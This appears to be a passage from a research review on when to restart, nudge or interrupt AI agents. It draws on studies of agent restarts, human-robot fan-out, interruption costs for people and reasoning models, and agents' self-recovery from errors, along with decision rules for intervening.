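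Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, found the same pattern in 147,002 recorded runs from four combinations of model and harness. They measured how strongly outcomes clustered by task, on a scale from 0 (the task makes no difference) to 1 (all attempts at a task end alike). The four combinations scored between 0.71 and 0.82.

This clustering limits the value of even a very good detector. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, consider an alarm that triggers one restart. Let $q$ be the chance that the current run would succeed if left alone and $p$ the chance that a fresh run would succeed with the remaining budget. If the alarm flags a share $\tau$ of the runs that would fail and a share $\phi$ of those that would succeed, the change in the success rate is

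$$G = (1-q)\,\tau\,p - q\,\phi\,(1-p)$$

The first term counts failures that the restart turns into successes, and the second counts successes that it loses. Suppose $q$ is one half and an alarm is right 90% of the time about both kinds of run. If a fresh run succeeds 80% of the time, the alarm raises the success rate by 35 percentage points. If a fresh run cannot succeed, the same alarm lowers the success rate by 5 points, because its only effect is to stop runs that would have succeeded.

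### Fresh starts for coding agents

Fresh starts have worked best on short tasks, where an agent has little work to lose. In *The Debugging Decay Index*, Adnan and Kuhn (2025) had models write small functions from the HumanEval benchmark and correct them after failed tests. They modelled the success of correction attempt $t$ as $E_0 e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the rate of decay, and found that most models lost 60–80% of their debugging ability within two or three attempts.

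They then used each model's decay rate to decide when to clear the conversation and start again from the problem statement, keeping the total at six attempts. Restarting at 80% decay improved all nine models tested, and restarting at 50% improved seven. Llama 3.1 8B gained the most, going from 72.6% of problems solved to 82.3% with the earlier restart. Several of the other gains were small. Devstral's best result was 0.6 points above its baseline, or about one problem.

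The success rate may decay because the model keeps using its first faulty approach, or because the easy problems get solved early and only harder ones remain. The second cause alone would give fresh starts no advantage, so the gains from restarting suggest that the old conversation was doing some harm. The models were small or older, and the restart points came from the same benchmark that was used to measure the gains.

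In larger tasks, the right cutoff depends heavily on the model. Jain and Vedam gave two models a total of 30 calls for each of seven repairs to SymPy, a mathematics library. They used recorded runs to calculate how restarting after every 16 calls would have changed the success rate. For GPT-5.6 Luna, which usually finished early, the rate rose from 82.9% to 85.1%. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, it fell from 68.6% to 26.3%, because many of its successful runs needed more than 16 calls. The universal sequences did worse, and solved nothing with DeepSeek because none of them allowed a run as long as its shortest recorded success.

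Even Luna's small gain came from a single failed run on one task, and it did not reappear on 12 new tasks. Luna always solved seven of those within 15 calls, so the cutoff never interrupted those runs. On the five harder tasks, it succeeded once in 25 attempts, at call 23, and the cutoff would have prevented that success. Choosing the cutoff from past tasks was also risky. When Jain and Vedam picked the best cutoff on six of the original tasks and applied it to the seventh, Luna averaged 75.5%, compared with 82.9% without interruption. The main cause was one task that took between 8 and 16 calls, while the best cutoff on the other six was 10.

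A restart also throws away the time an agent has spent finding its way around the code. Srinivasan and colleagues used their recorded runs to simulate restarts after 20,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text), with various caps on total tokens. Letting the first run continue gave a higher success rate at a lower average cost in 216 of 224 settings. In half of those settings, continuing was almost certain to do better because the cap left the second run too few tokens to finish. With the two larger caps, 75,000 and 100,000 tokens, continuing still did better in 111 of 112 settings. In one typical setting, continuing solved 28.7% of tasks, compared with 20.7% when a monitor restarted the half of the runs that looked worst.

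The monitors could not identify which runs to stop. Given a successful and a failed attempt at the same task, both cut off at 20,000 tokens, they picked the successful one about half the time, no better than chance. Most agents had already run tests by then, so the poor result was not simply due to having too little activity to judge.

Restarting at the right step can work better than continuing. Shen and colleagues resumed failed runs many times from different steps and measured how often the agent then succeeded. They looked for the first step at which a fresh start had a clearly better chance than continuing. For 30 failed runs that had such a step, 240 real restarts succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. The step came early, at step 7 on average. But the measurements took about 331 resumed runs for each failed one, far too many for everyday use, and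 simpler methods didn't work. In simulation, restarting every run at step 10 lowered the success rate by 7 points, and restarting where a language model had identified the first mistake lowered it by 3 to 8 points.

A restart does better if the new run can use some of the old one's work, as with the solvers that keep their records of dead ends. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small monitor to stop runs that looked likely to fail, and allowed it to stop about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded. With Qwen3.6-27B, restarting from scratch raised the share of tasks solved only from 66.6% to 66.8%. When the new run could inspect the old run's code edits and choose whether to apply them, the share rose to 71.8%.

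Most of that advantage seems to come from runs that the monitor stopped by mistake. Of these, 27.5% failed after a restart from scratch, but only 8.8% failed when the edits were available. The method with edits used 43.8% more tokens than running the agent once without a monitor, while restarting from scratch used 18.2% more.

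## What interruptions cost: robot operators, people at work and reasoning models

Restarting an agent discards some of its work. Many interruptions also take a person's time, because someone has to look at the agent, work out what is wrong and decide what to do. Robotics researchers measured this time long before language-model agents existed, because they wanted to know how many robots one operator could manage.

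### One operator, several robots

A search robot might drive towards a point its operator has chosen and stop at the first obstacle. It makes good progress just after an instruction, but the longer the operator ignores it, the more likely it is to have stopped. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) defines neglect time as how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it going again, including the time spent working out what went wrong. Fan-out is the number of robots one person can manage at once.

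Their formula starts from the share of the operator's time that one robot takes up. With $NT$ for neglect time and $IE$ for interaction effort, which is roughly the interaction time,

$$\text{share} = \frac{IE}{IE + NT}, \qquad FO = \frac{1}{\text{share}} = \frac{IE + NT}{IE}$$

A robot that runs unattended for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of help takes up 4 minutes in every 24, or a sixth of the operator's time, so the fan-out is 6.

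Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, used a slightly different formula, $FO = AT/IT$. Here $IT$ is the interaction time and $AT$ is the activity time, which runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. A robot may be active during part of the interaction, as a car is while its driver steers. If $O$ is the share of the interaction time during which the robot is working, then $AT = NT + O \times IT$. Treating effort as time, the two definitions become

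$$FO_{2003} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1, \qquad FO_{2004} = \frac{NT}{IT} + O$$

The two formulas agree if the robot works throughout the interaction. If the robot in the example stands still while it gets help, the later formula gives 5 instead of 6. The operator can look after six robots either way, but one of them is always standing still.

Olsen and Wood tested their formula on simulated robots that searched mazes for 10 targets. Each volunteer had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and the researchers measured fan-out as the average number that were moving. Groups of eight people raced for cash prizes, because some earlier paid volunteers had not tried very hard. All the robots had the same controls but differed in how they dealt with obstacles.

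| Robot | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | Fan-out, 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at an obstacle | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bounces off and tries to continue | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Plans a route around obstacles it can sense | 5.11 | 9.09 |

Dividing activity time by fan-out gave nearly the same interaction effort for all three robots, as the formula predicts when the controls are the same. This confirms the formula less strongly than it seems to, because the average number of moving robots is the activity time multiplied by the rate of commands. Dividing activity time by that number gives the average time between commands. The races therefore showed that people issued commands at a similar pace whichever robots they had, and could keep more robots moving when each one ran longer per command.

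The researchers first tried to measure neglect time without an operator, by giving a robot a random goal and timing how long it made progress. The results were too high because real operators redirected a robot as soon as they saw it heading for a dead end, and gave short, safe goals to robots they did not trust. The same can happen with a software agent. If its user checks on it every five minutes, its ability to work alone for an hour does not increase fan-out.

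The formulas also leave out the time a robot waits when the operator is already helping another. Suppose the operator in the example has six robots that stand still while they get help, and that the 20 and 4 minutes are averages of times that vary randomly (with exponential distributions). A standard queueing calculation then gives an average of 4.0 working robots instead of 5. A stopped robot waits almost six minutes on average before the operator turns to it, even though the operator is idle 19% of the time.

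Switching between robots reduces the number further. An operator has to choose which robot to help, catch up on its situation, plan what it should do and give the command. Olsen and Goodrich thought catching up was probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots were. If catching up adds one minute to each interaction in the example, the 2003 formula gives a fan-out of 5, and the average number of robots working, out of six, falls to 3.5.

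When Olsen and Wood varied the speed of the bouncing robots, operators kept 4.44 of the slowest robots moving, compared with 1.62 of the fastest, because the slowest could run longest between commands. But each command to the slow robots took about 39% more effort, probably because the operators had more robots to watch and switch between.

Software can make it easier for an operator to choose which robot to help by directing them to the one that seems to need it most. Olsen and Goodrich warn that such software would keep sending the operator to a robot with a broken wheel, although the best response may be to abandon it. An agent stuck on an impossible task would cause the same problem if a dashboard ranked agents only by lack of progress.

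### When an early command does harm

A swarm of robots may need time to settle after each instruction, so leaving it alone for a while can be better than commanding it again at once. *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) calls this neglect benevolence. The concept of neglect time, by contrast, is based on the assumption that performance gets worse while the operator is away.

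In the experiment, an operator steered 40 simulated robots around a field by broadcasting a direction. Each robot misread the direction by a random amount. Every two seconds, it replaced its heading with the average of its own and its neighbours' headings, so connected robots gradually aligned. A new command brought the errors back, and the averaging had to start again. An operator who quickly corrected a spreading swarm could therefore make it spread out more. This mattered because a target counted as found only when at least six robots detected it at once.

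Twenty-one people each tried three versions of the task. In the second and third, signals took 10 seconds to travel each way, so operators waited 20 seconds to see the effect of a command. The third also showed a prediction of where the robots would be.

| Condition | Commands | Connectivity of the swarm | Targets found (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 27.8 | 0.084 | 19.9 |
| Delay | 17.8 | 0.111 | 16.7 |
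| Delay with prediction | 18.9 | 0.116 | 18.9 |

The delay led operators to give fewer commands, and the swarm held together better, as neglect benevolence predicts. But operators found significantly fewer targets with the delay alone, and did about as well with the prediction added as they did with no delay. The delay also left operators looking at old information, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of waiting from the harm of a stale display. A cleaner test would have had some operators wait between commands without a signal delay.

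*Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey, suggests using the time since the last command to help estimate whether a swarm is ready for another. A harness could similarly require a minimum number of steps between nudges. An agent that has just been nudged may spend several steps rereading files before its results improve, and a monitor that judges it again after one step might send a second nudge before the first has had any effect. The minimum would prevent this, but it would also delay help for an agent that misunderstood the first nudge.

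### Interrupting the person

When an agent stops for a forced check-in, it often interrupts a person who is doing something else. *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction* (McFarlane, 2002) distinguished four ways of deciding when to interrupt someone.

| Method | When the interruption happens | Example with a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
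| Immediate | At once | The agent's question takes over the screen |
| Negotiated | When the person chooses, after an alert | An icon shows that an agent is waiting |
| Mediated | When software judges that the person is free | The question waits until the person stops typing |
| Scheduled | At times fixed in advance | All questions arrive on the hour |

McFarlane had 36 people play a video game in which they caught falling characters, while a simple matching task kept interrupting them. No method of interrupting was best on every measure. People performed well when they could negotiate when to switch tasks, but they sometimes put off the matching. Immediate interruptions got the matching done promptly but disrupted the game. McFarlane concluded that negotiation was the best general choice unless even small delays mattered. By that reasoning, an agent with a question about wording can display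 an icon and wait for a response, but one that is about to overwrite a database should interrupt at once.

Psychologists measure part of the harm from an interruption as resumption lag, the time between the end of the interruption and the person's first action on the original task. In *Preparing to Resume an Interrupted Task* (2003), Trafton, Altmann and colleagues gave some participants eight seconds' warning before each interruption. These participants used the time to prepare and resumed faster than those who got no warning, although the group without warnings improved with practice. Giving notice of a check-in before an answer is required could help in the same way.

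The timing of an interruption also matters. In *On the Need for Attention-Aware Systems*, Bailey and Konstan (2006) found that people interrupted in the middle of a task took 3% to 27% longer, made twice as many errors and reported 31% to 106% more annoyance than when the same interruptions came between two tasks.

Software developers seem to have similar preferences. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) tested an assistant that offered suggestions without being asked, and recorded 229 offers over five days. Developers were most receptive at natural breaks in their work, such as after committing code, and often found offers during focused work intrusive. The study was small, with 18 machines at the start and only 8 still in active use on the fifth day.

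People can take much longer to recover fully from an interruption than to take their first action after it. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites earlier research in which developers needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover during a bug fix and 30 to 60 minutes during work on architecture or security. Someone who spends 4 minutes in every 24 on an agent appears to have 20 minutes free for other work. If that work is a bug fix and recovery takes 10 minutes, only half of the free time is fully productive. If it is a security review, recovery takes at least 30 minutes, so the next check-in comes before the person has recovered.

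Frequent check-ins may also make people more likely to approve a harmful action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks by default for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A better approach may be to check in only when something suggests trouble. In a survey of developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% reported watching an agent's output and intervening when needed. Developers tended to want check-ins for the same problems that made them intervene. Of those who intervened when agents took too much time or money, 63% wanted a check-in when time or token use exceeded expectations. Of those who intervened over misunderstandings, 66% wanted one when the instructions were ambiguous. These are stated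 preferences, so they don't show that such check-ins would catch more problems. Some interventions may not need a person. At Meta, automatic nudges reduced how often engineers had to step in.

### Interrupting a model while it reasons

An interruption can also make the model itself perform worse. Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and a user or a harness may interrupt it. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2025) tests how such interruptions affect performance on mathematics and programming problems.

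They first let each model solve a problem without interruption and recorded its reasoning. They then cut the reasoning off at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, inserted an interruption and let the model continue from there. For an interruption $i$ at position $X$, they measured the accuracy

$$A_i(X) = \Pr[a' = a^* \mid X, i]$$

where $a'$ is the model's final answer and $a^*$ the correct one. They also counted how much text the model produced after the interruption. The main experiments used Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2, which are small open models, and the interruptions took three forms.

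A hard interruption ended the reasoning and required the model to answer. Accuracy was usually lower when the interruption came earlier. However, the models often kept reasoning in the answer itself, which on hard problems could be up to ten times as long as usual. Wu and colleagues call this reasoning leakage. In programming tasks, Qwen3-8B filled the comments in its code with paragraphs of trial and error. A harness that stops the reasoning to save time may therefore save much less than its designers expect.

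A soft interruption asked the model to answer faster but let it continue reasoning. This did little harm on easy problems. On harder ones, GPT-OSS and Qwen3 sometimes ended their reasoning almost immediately and gave a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by up to 30%. The researchers called this "panic", a term that here describes only behaviour. In one example, GPT-OSS had to find the chance that a lottery prize winner had won the grand prize. It had already worked out that 115 draws win a prize and one of them wins the grand prize, so the chance was 1 in 115. After the request to hurry, it calculated 115 again but answered 1 in 105.

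The study counted a case as panic if the model ended its reasoning after using less than 1% of its remaining space for text. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, GPT-OSS-20B panicked in 30.5% of cases when the request came 30% of the way through its reasoning, and in 4.6% when it came 90% of the way through. These figures are not error rates, because they include any cases where the model stopped suddenly but answered correctly. When the request came late, models sometimes wrote more text responding to it than they would have needed to finish.

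The third form of interruption gave the model new information. The researchers altered each problem so that its answer changed, then sent a correction partway through. For example, the model might start by looking for the smallest perimeter of a triangle with two sides of length 10 and a third side of prime length. The answer is 22. The correction changes the two sides to 8, allows any whole number for the third and asks for the largest perimeter, which is 31. Accuracy dropped by up to 60% when such updates came late in the reasoning.

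About 80% of the errors after updates involved what the study calls self-doubt. The model questioned whether the update was right and kept solving the original problem, even though its instructions had told it to expect updates. The researchers reduced this by adding a few sentences, written as if by the model, saying it had verified that the update came from the user. This removed the problem on the two easier mathematics tests, but accuracy was still lower on AIME and on programming. The added text is also risky outside an experiment, because the model has not verified anything. A harness should add it only after the harness itself has checked where the message came from.

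With the added text, continuing after an update usually took less reasoning in total than starting again. On the programming tasks, GPT-OSS used at most 110% of its original reasoning, even when the update came 90% of the way through. Starting again at that point would take roughly 190%, counting the discarded reasoning. This favours a nudge over a restart when the model only needs a new fact, provided it uses that fact.

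Unlike people, the models did not benefit from interruptions at natural boundaries. Qwen3-8B did about equally well on the mathematics problems whether it was interrupted at the end of a paragraph or in the middle of a sentence. Larger models were not reliably better. GPT-OSS-120B showed less reasoning leakage than the 20B version but had a higher panic rate, 52.8% compared with 30.7%. The study does not include the strongest commercial models because their makers do not let outsiders edit a model's reasoning as it runs.

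*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that models were much more resilient to a different kind of interference. It altered the reasoning steps of open models, for instance by inserting a wrong step, and most models noticed and recovered. The two strongest, EXAONE-Deep-32B and QwQ-32B, stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps. The two studies' results may differ because a model can detect a wrong step by checking it against the problem, but when an update changes the problem, the same check leads the model to reject the update.

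Interruptions can also be useful when a system is designed for them. Li and Shi (2026), in *Never Stop Thinking*, built a voice agent that starts reasoning while the user is still speaking. A small program repeatedly closes the model's current stretch of reasoning, adds the latest words or search results, and lets it continue with its earlier thoughts still available. When a user asked a long-winded question about the weather in Denver, the agent gave the forecast three seconds before the user finished speaking. In live tests, the method reduced the average delay before a reply by 19%. It was less clear whether the answers improved, because one AI judge preferred the interrupted model's replies and a second preferred those of the same model without the extra reasoning.

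### Interrupting an agent between actions

An agent's harness usually doesn't have to interrupt a chain of reasoning, because it can add a message between actions. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Users Change Their Mind*, with agents carrying out 165 tasks on realistic websites. Each agent began with a request that was incomplete, wrong or too restrictive. A message corrected the request after about 60% of the steps the agent had needed for the original version. The agent kept its history, and the website stayed as it was.

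When the message added a missing detail, Claude Opus 4.5 eventually completed about 55% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 44%. Most of the successes came within ten actions of the message. Both models did far better than in comparison runs without the message, but in those runs they never received the detail they needed. The gain shows that the models could use a correction, but the interruption may still have done some harm. Measuring that harm would require a third group of agents that had the full request from the start.

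Some evidence suggests that interruptions can do harm. Sonnet completed 22 tasks without the extra detail but failed 4 of them when it was interrupted, and Opus failed 1 of 22. Such small numbers could easily be chance, since an agent may succeed on one run and fail on the next without any interruption.

The study also shows that a correction can fail even when the agent acknowledges it. One agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user gave a new starting point, a museum called Randyland. In the failed run, the old starting point remained in the map website's form, so the agent reported times for the wrong journey. In the successful run, the agent changed the form and recalculated the route before answering. A harness that sends a correction should therefore check that the agent has also updated whatever depended on the old assumption.

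The best time to interrupt depended on the model. Opus completed 47% of the tasks when the message came 20% of the way through and 57% when it came at 80%. Sonnet's completion rate fell slightly over the same range, from 47% to 42%. Opus may have done better with late messages because it could reuse more of its earlier work, but a single set of runs is weak evidence for that. These experiments did not change the models' weights, whereas an interruption during training can change what a model learns.

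### How often people interrupt coding agents

People already interrupt coding agents often enough for the drawbacks of interruption to matter. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined use of Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026 and found that new users interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

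Experienced users also let the agent act without approval for each step more often, in over 40% of sessions compared with about 20% for newer users. Anthropic attributes this to people moving from approving every action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which would need more corrections anyway.

Most interruptions were unrelated to a stuck agent. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. If that share is the same for new and experienced users, new users interrupted about 0.9% of turns for this reason and experienced users about 1.5%. Some of those agents were probably working normally, like the silent scikit-learn build, and users will have missed others that were stuck. Claude classified the interruptions,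 so the percentages are approximate.

An agent can also stop on its own. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping, accounting for 35% of stops, was to offer a choice between approaches. Such questions can prevent mistakes, but they also interrupt the person, and Anthropic notes that some may be unnecessary or come at the wrong moment.

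*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a different balance between user interruptions and agent questions. It covers almost 18,000 sessions shared voluntarily by open-source developers, about 69% of them with Claude Code. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users, but the agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification. The two studies cover different users and periods, and they may not count the same things as questions. Users also pushed back in 45.7% of turns, for example by correcting the agent or reporting that its work had failed. They therefore made most of their corrections after the agent had stopped, rather than by interrupting it.

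The same data give a rough idea of how many coding agents one person could manage. Anthropic's turn length is close to Olsen and Wood's activity time, except that it includes time an agent spends looping. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. If every turn were that long and the user needed 15 seconds to read the result and reply, the fan-out would be 3, before allowing for queues or switching. One turn in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes. A person could in principle supervise many agents that worked for that long, but each agent could also be stuck for much longer before anyone noticed.

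Neither dataset shows whether users interrupted at the right time. In the 50 *SWE-chat* sessions with the lowest success ratings, users often stopped the agent before it had produced anything useful. This may have saved some of them an hour of waiting, but some of the agents may have been about to succeed.

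## Waiting or intervening: 1,403 agent errors

A user who stops an agent after a mistake can't tell whether the agent was about to correct it. In *When to Intervene*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents correct their own mistakes. They built the ReInBench dataset from 1,259 trajectories, identified 1,403 errors, and recorded whether the agent resolved each one without outside help. Agents resolved 725, just over half.

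The errors include loops and other stalls, but also errors that don't leave the agent stuck, such as a typing mistake it may fix a moment later. In every case, a monitor has to choose between helping now and letting the agent continue.

### Labelling errors and recoveries

The trajectories came from two existing collections. In the first, agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 carried out desktop tasks from the benchmark OSWorld, such as editing a spreadsheet. In the second, the SeeAct agent, running GPT-5, carried out tasks on websites. Stronger models exist today.

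For each error, the researchers noted when it first occurred, when the agent visibly recognised it, and when the recorded state showed that it no longer blocked the agent. In one run, an agent searching for a flight on Delta's website selected the browser's address bar at step 3 instead of the departure field. It typed "SEA" there, recognised the problem at step 5 and reopened Delta's site at step 8. Counting from the error, recognition took two steps and recovery took five.

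In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the agent never visibly recognised the error. For example, an agent might keep switching between two product pages, then buy the product that fits the budget.

Two language models, GPT-6.1-sol and GLM-5.3-Flash, labelled the errors independently, and three researchers then checked every label. When the models disagreed, the researchers reread the whole trajectory and discussed it until they agreed. The researchers could see the models' labels while checking, so they may have accepted some mistakes they would not have made themselves.

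ReInBench counts a recovery whether the agent undoes its error or finds another valid route. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test, which requires the agent to return to an earlier good state from which the original remaining actions would still complete the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 seldom did this without being told to, and EvoCUA-32B, an open model trained for computer use, did so less than 1% of the time. The stricter test rejects many useful recoveries, but it can detect damage that ReInBench's definition may miss, such as a file the agent overwrote before finding another route.

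### How often and how quickly agents recovered

Agents recovered from 659 of 1,202 errors on desktop tasks (54.8%) and from 66 of 201 on Web tasks (32.8%).

| Model | Tasks | Trajectories | Errors | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop | 304 | 588 | 45.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desktop | 339 | 343 | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Desktop | 343 | 271 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5 | Web | 273 | 201 | 32.8% |

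Claude Sonnet 4.5 made about half as many errors per run as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and recovered from a larger share of them. On tasks where all three desktop models made errors, Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64.4% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 from 52.7% and Claude 3.7 from 43.8%, so easier tasks don't explain the difference in recovery.

The lower rate on Web tasks is harder to interpret because the model and the software around it were also different. In addition, the Web trajectories contained no screenshots, so the researchers could confirm some recoveries only if later feedback showed them, and they may have missed others.

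Most recoveries were quick, with a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on Web tasks, but the slowest took 78 and 48 steps respectively. Agents usually recognized an error about one step after making it. Of the desktop recoveries with a visible moment of recognition, 73.3% took at most two more steps.

These times cover only the errors that agents resolved. An error counts as unrecovered if the run ended before the agent fixed it, even if the agent was close. Of all desktop errors, agents resolved roughly 27% within two steps and another 27% later, and left 45% unresolved.

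### Later errors and completed tasks

Duan and colleagues also asked whether agents learn from a recovery during the same run. They paired each resolved error with every error that began after its recovery, which gave 613 pairs. Agents recovered from the later error in 76.0% of pairs where both errors were of the same type, such as typing in the wrong field, and in 47.5% of pairs where the types differed. When an agent recovered from both errors, the second recovery took no more steps than the first in 79.4% of same-type pairs and 52.5% of different-type pairs.

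The agent may be reusing a correction that is still in its context, but the same pattern could appear without any learning. Some types of error are easy to fix, and a same-type pair is counted only if the agent has already fixed one error of that type, so easy types are overrepresented in these pairs. An agent that had fully learned from its mistake might not repeat it, and would then add no same-type pair. The pairs also overlap, so a few error-filled runs can dominate the result. A run with ten errors, each resolved before the next began, supplies 45 pairs. A fairer test would compare the later errors with first errors of the same type made by the same model in other runs.

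Recovery was also associated with completing the task. Among the 727 trajectories with at least one error, agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 20.6% when they recovered from none and 18.0% when they recovered from only some. But easy tasks and strong models make both recovery and completion more likely. The groups also differ in the number of errors, since a partial recovery requires at least two and a full recovery only one.

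Helping an agent recover from its errors would therefore not necessarily raise its chance of success from 20.6% to 60.0%. Some errors may not need fixing, since about a fifth of the runs without any recovery still succeeded.

### Predicting recovery

If a monitor knew which errors an agent would resolve, it could save its help for the others. Duan and colleagues built a predictor called ReCoF for this purpose. It receives the task and up to five recent steps, ending with the error, and works in three stages:

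1. Pretrained networks convert the text and screenshots into numbers. Small classifiers, trained on past errors with known outcomes, use these numbers to score how likely the agent is to stay stuck on the error.
2. A language model, GLM-5.3-Flash, reads the same steps and gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether the agent will recover.
3. A logistic regression combines the scores and the verdict into a single prediction.

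The verdict also changes how much each classifier counts. Let $a$ be 1 if the language model predicts no recovery and 0 if it predicts recovery. Up to scaling, classifier $j$ then has the weight

$$w_j(a) = w_j^{(p)} + (2a-1)\,w_j^{(r)}$$

If the two learned numbers on the right are 0.5 and 0.3, the classifier's weight is 0.8 when the language model predicts no recovery and 0.2 when it predicts recovery.

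The researchers tested ReCoF on 238 desktop errors from tasks it had not seen in training. They compared it with five other methods, including adapted versions of *Sentry* and of the nudging system in *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The *Wink* system was built for coding agents, and some of its nudges to them proved redundant. The main measure was macro-F1, which is high when a method finds both recoveries and non-recoveries and raises few false alarms about either.

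| Model | Macro-F1, ReCoF | Macro-F1, best other method | Unrecovered errors missed | Flagged errors that would have recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5 | 68.8 | 25% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2 | 72.9 | 36% | 28% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 73.0 | 61.7 | 41% | 29% |

ReCoF had the best average score for every model, but its lead for Sonnet 4.5 was smaller than the variation between its training runs. The other results also rest on few cases. The published percentages imply that the test contained 94 unrecovered errors, only 18 of them from Kimi K2.5. ReCoF missed about 30% of the 94 errors.

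The test was also easier than live monitoring because the researchers told ReCoF where each error had occurred. They had found the errors by reviewing the whole trajectory. A live monitor would first have to detect the error, and would make further mistakes in detecting it.

The study used recordings of agents working without help, so it can't show whether a nudge or a restart would have freed the agents that stayed stuck, or how often either would have disturbed the rest.

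### A rule for intervening

A monitor therefore needs to know the likely effects of its help as well as the chance of recovery. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent will recover by itself, $B$ the expected benefit of helping an agent that would stay stuck, $H$ the expected harm of disturbing one that would recover, and $c$ the cost of the intervention. Intervening is worthwhile when

$$(1-p)B > pH + c, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p < \frac{B-c}{B+H}$$

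With the invented values $B=4$, $H=3$ and $c=0.5$, the expected benefit of intervening at the desktop recovery rate, $p=0.548$, is 0.452 × 4 = 1.81. The expected harm plus cost is 0.548 × 3 + 0.5 = 2.14, so the monitor should wait. At the Web rate, $p=0.328$, the benefit is 2.69 and the harm plus cost is 1.48, so it should intervene. The decision changes at $p = 3.5/7 = 0.5$.

Medicine has a similar rule. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's model, which gives the probability of disease at which treating a patient and not treating are equally good. Above that probability, the doctor should treat.

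Two experiments that did intervene give rough values for $B$ and $H$. One tested *Sentry*, which gives agents guidance when it detects a failure, at 200 points where it triggered. Each run was continued twice from the same state, once with the guidance and once without. Unaided agents recovered in 67 cases and guided agents in 121. Of the 133 agents that did not recover alone, 66 recovered with guidance, so $B$ is about 0.50 recoveries. Of the 67 that did recover alone, 12 failed to recover with guidance, so $H$ is about 0.18.

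*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) measured success on whole tasks instead. When a small model predicted that an agent would fail, the harness either undid the last action or added a warning. In a pilot with Qwen-3-8B on 50 simulated household tasks, this turned about 12% of failures into successes and about 56% of successes into failures. The paper's rule is the same as the one above, with these two rates as $B$ and $H$, no cost, and task success in place of recovery.

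| Source of the values | $B$ | $H$ | $c$ | Intervene if $p$ is below | At $p=0.548$ | At $p=0.328$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 4 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.50 | Wait | Intervene |
| *Sentry* | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.73 | Intervene | Intervene |
| Vasudev and colleagues | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.18 | Wait | Wait |

The same two recovery rates can thus justify always helping or never helping, depending on how agents respond to help. Intervention still helped slightly in the household pilot, because the agent failed 89% of the time without it and $p$ was only 0.11.

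Models can respond very differently to the same help. Given one failing and one successful run, the failure predictor of Vasudev and colleagues ranked them correctly about 94% of the time. Yet on a question-answering benchmark, acting on its predictions lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate by about 26 percentage points, while GLM-4.7's stayed the same under the best setting. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent would have succeeded immediately if left alone. Removing *Sentry*'s check for whether help was needed also did harm, lowering its score on simulated shopping tasks from 0.468 to 0.136, below the 0.170 of an agent with no help.

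Some of these apparent rescues and harms may be chance differences between runs. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed most of this variation by making Qwen3-14B always choose its most likely output. Partway through a household task, they showed the agent an observation that was two actions out of date. They then continued the run twice from the same state, making the agent look around again in one of the two continuations. Across 106 tasks, the extra look rescued 17 runs and ruined 10. When the observation had been correct, the extra look rescued 2 runs and ruined 6, so even looking again can make a run fail.

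Xiao and colleagues also trained a policy to estimate the chance of success without the extra look, $p_0$, and with it, $p_1$. The policy intervened only if an error seemed likely and the following score was high enough:

$$(1-p_0)\,p_1 - \lambda\,p_0\,(1-p_1)$$

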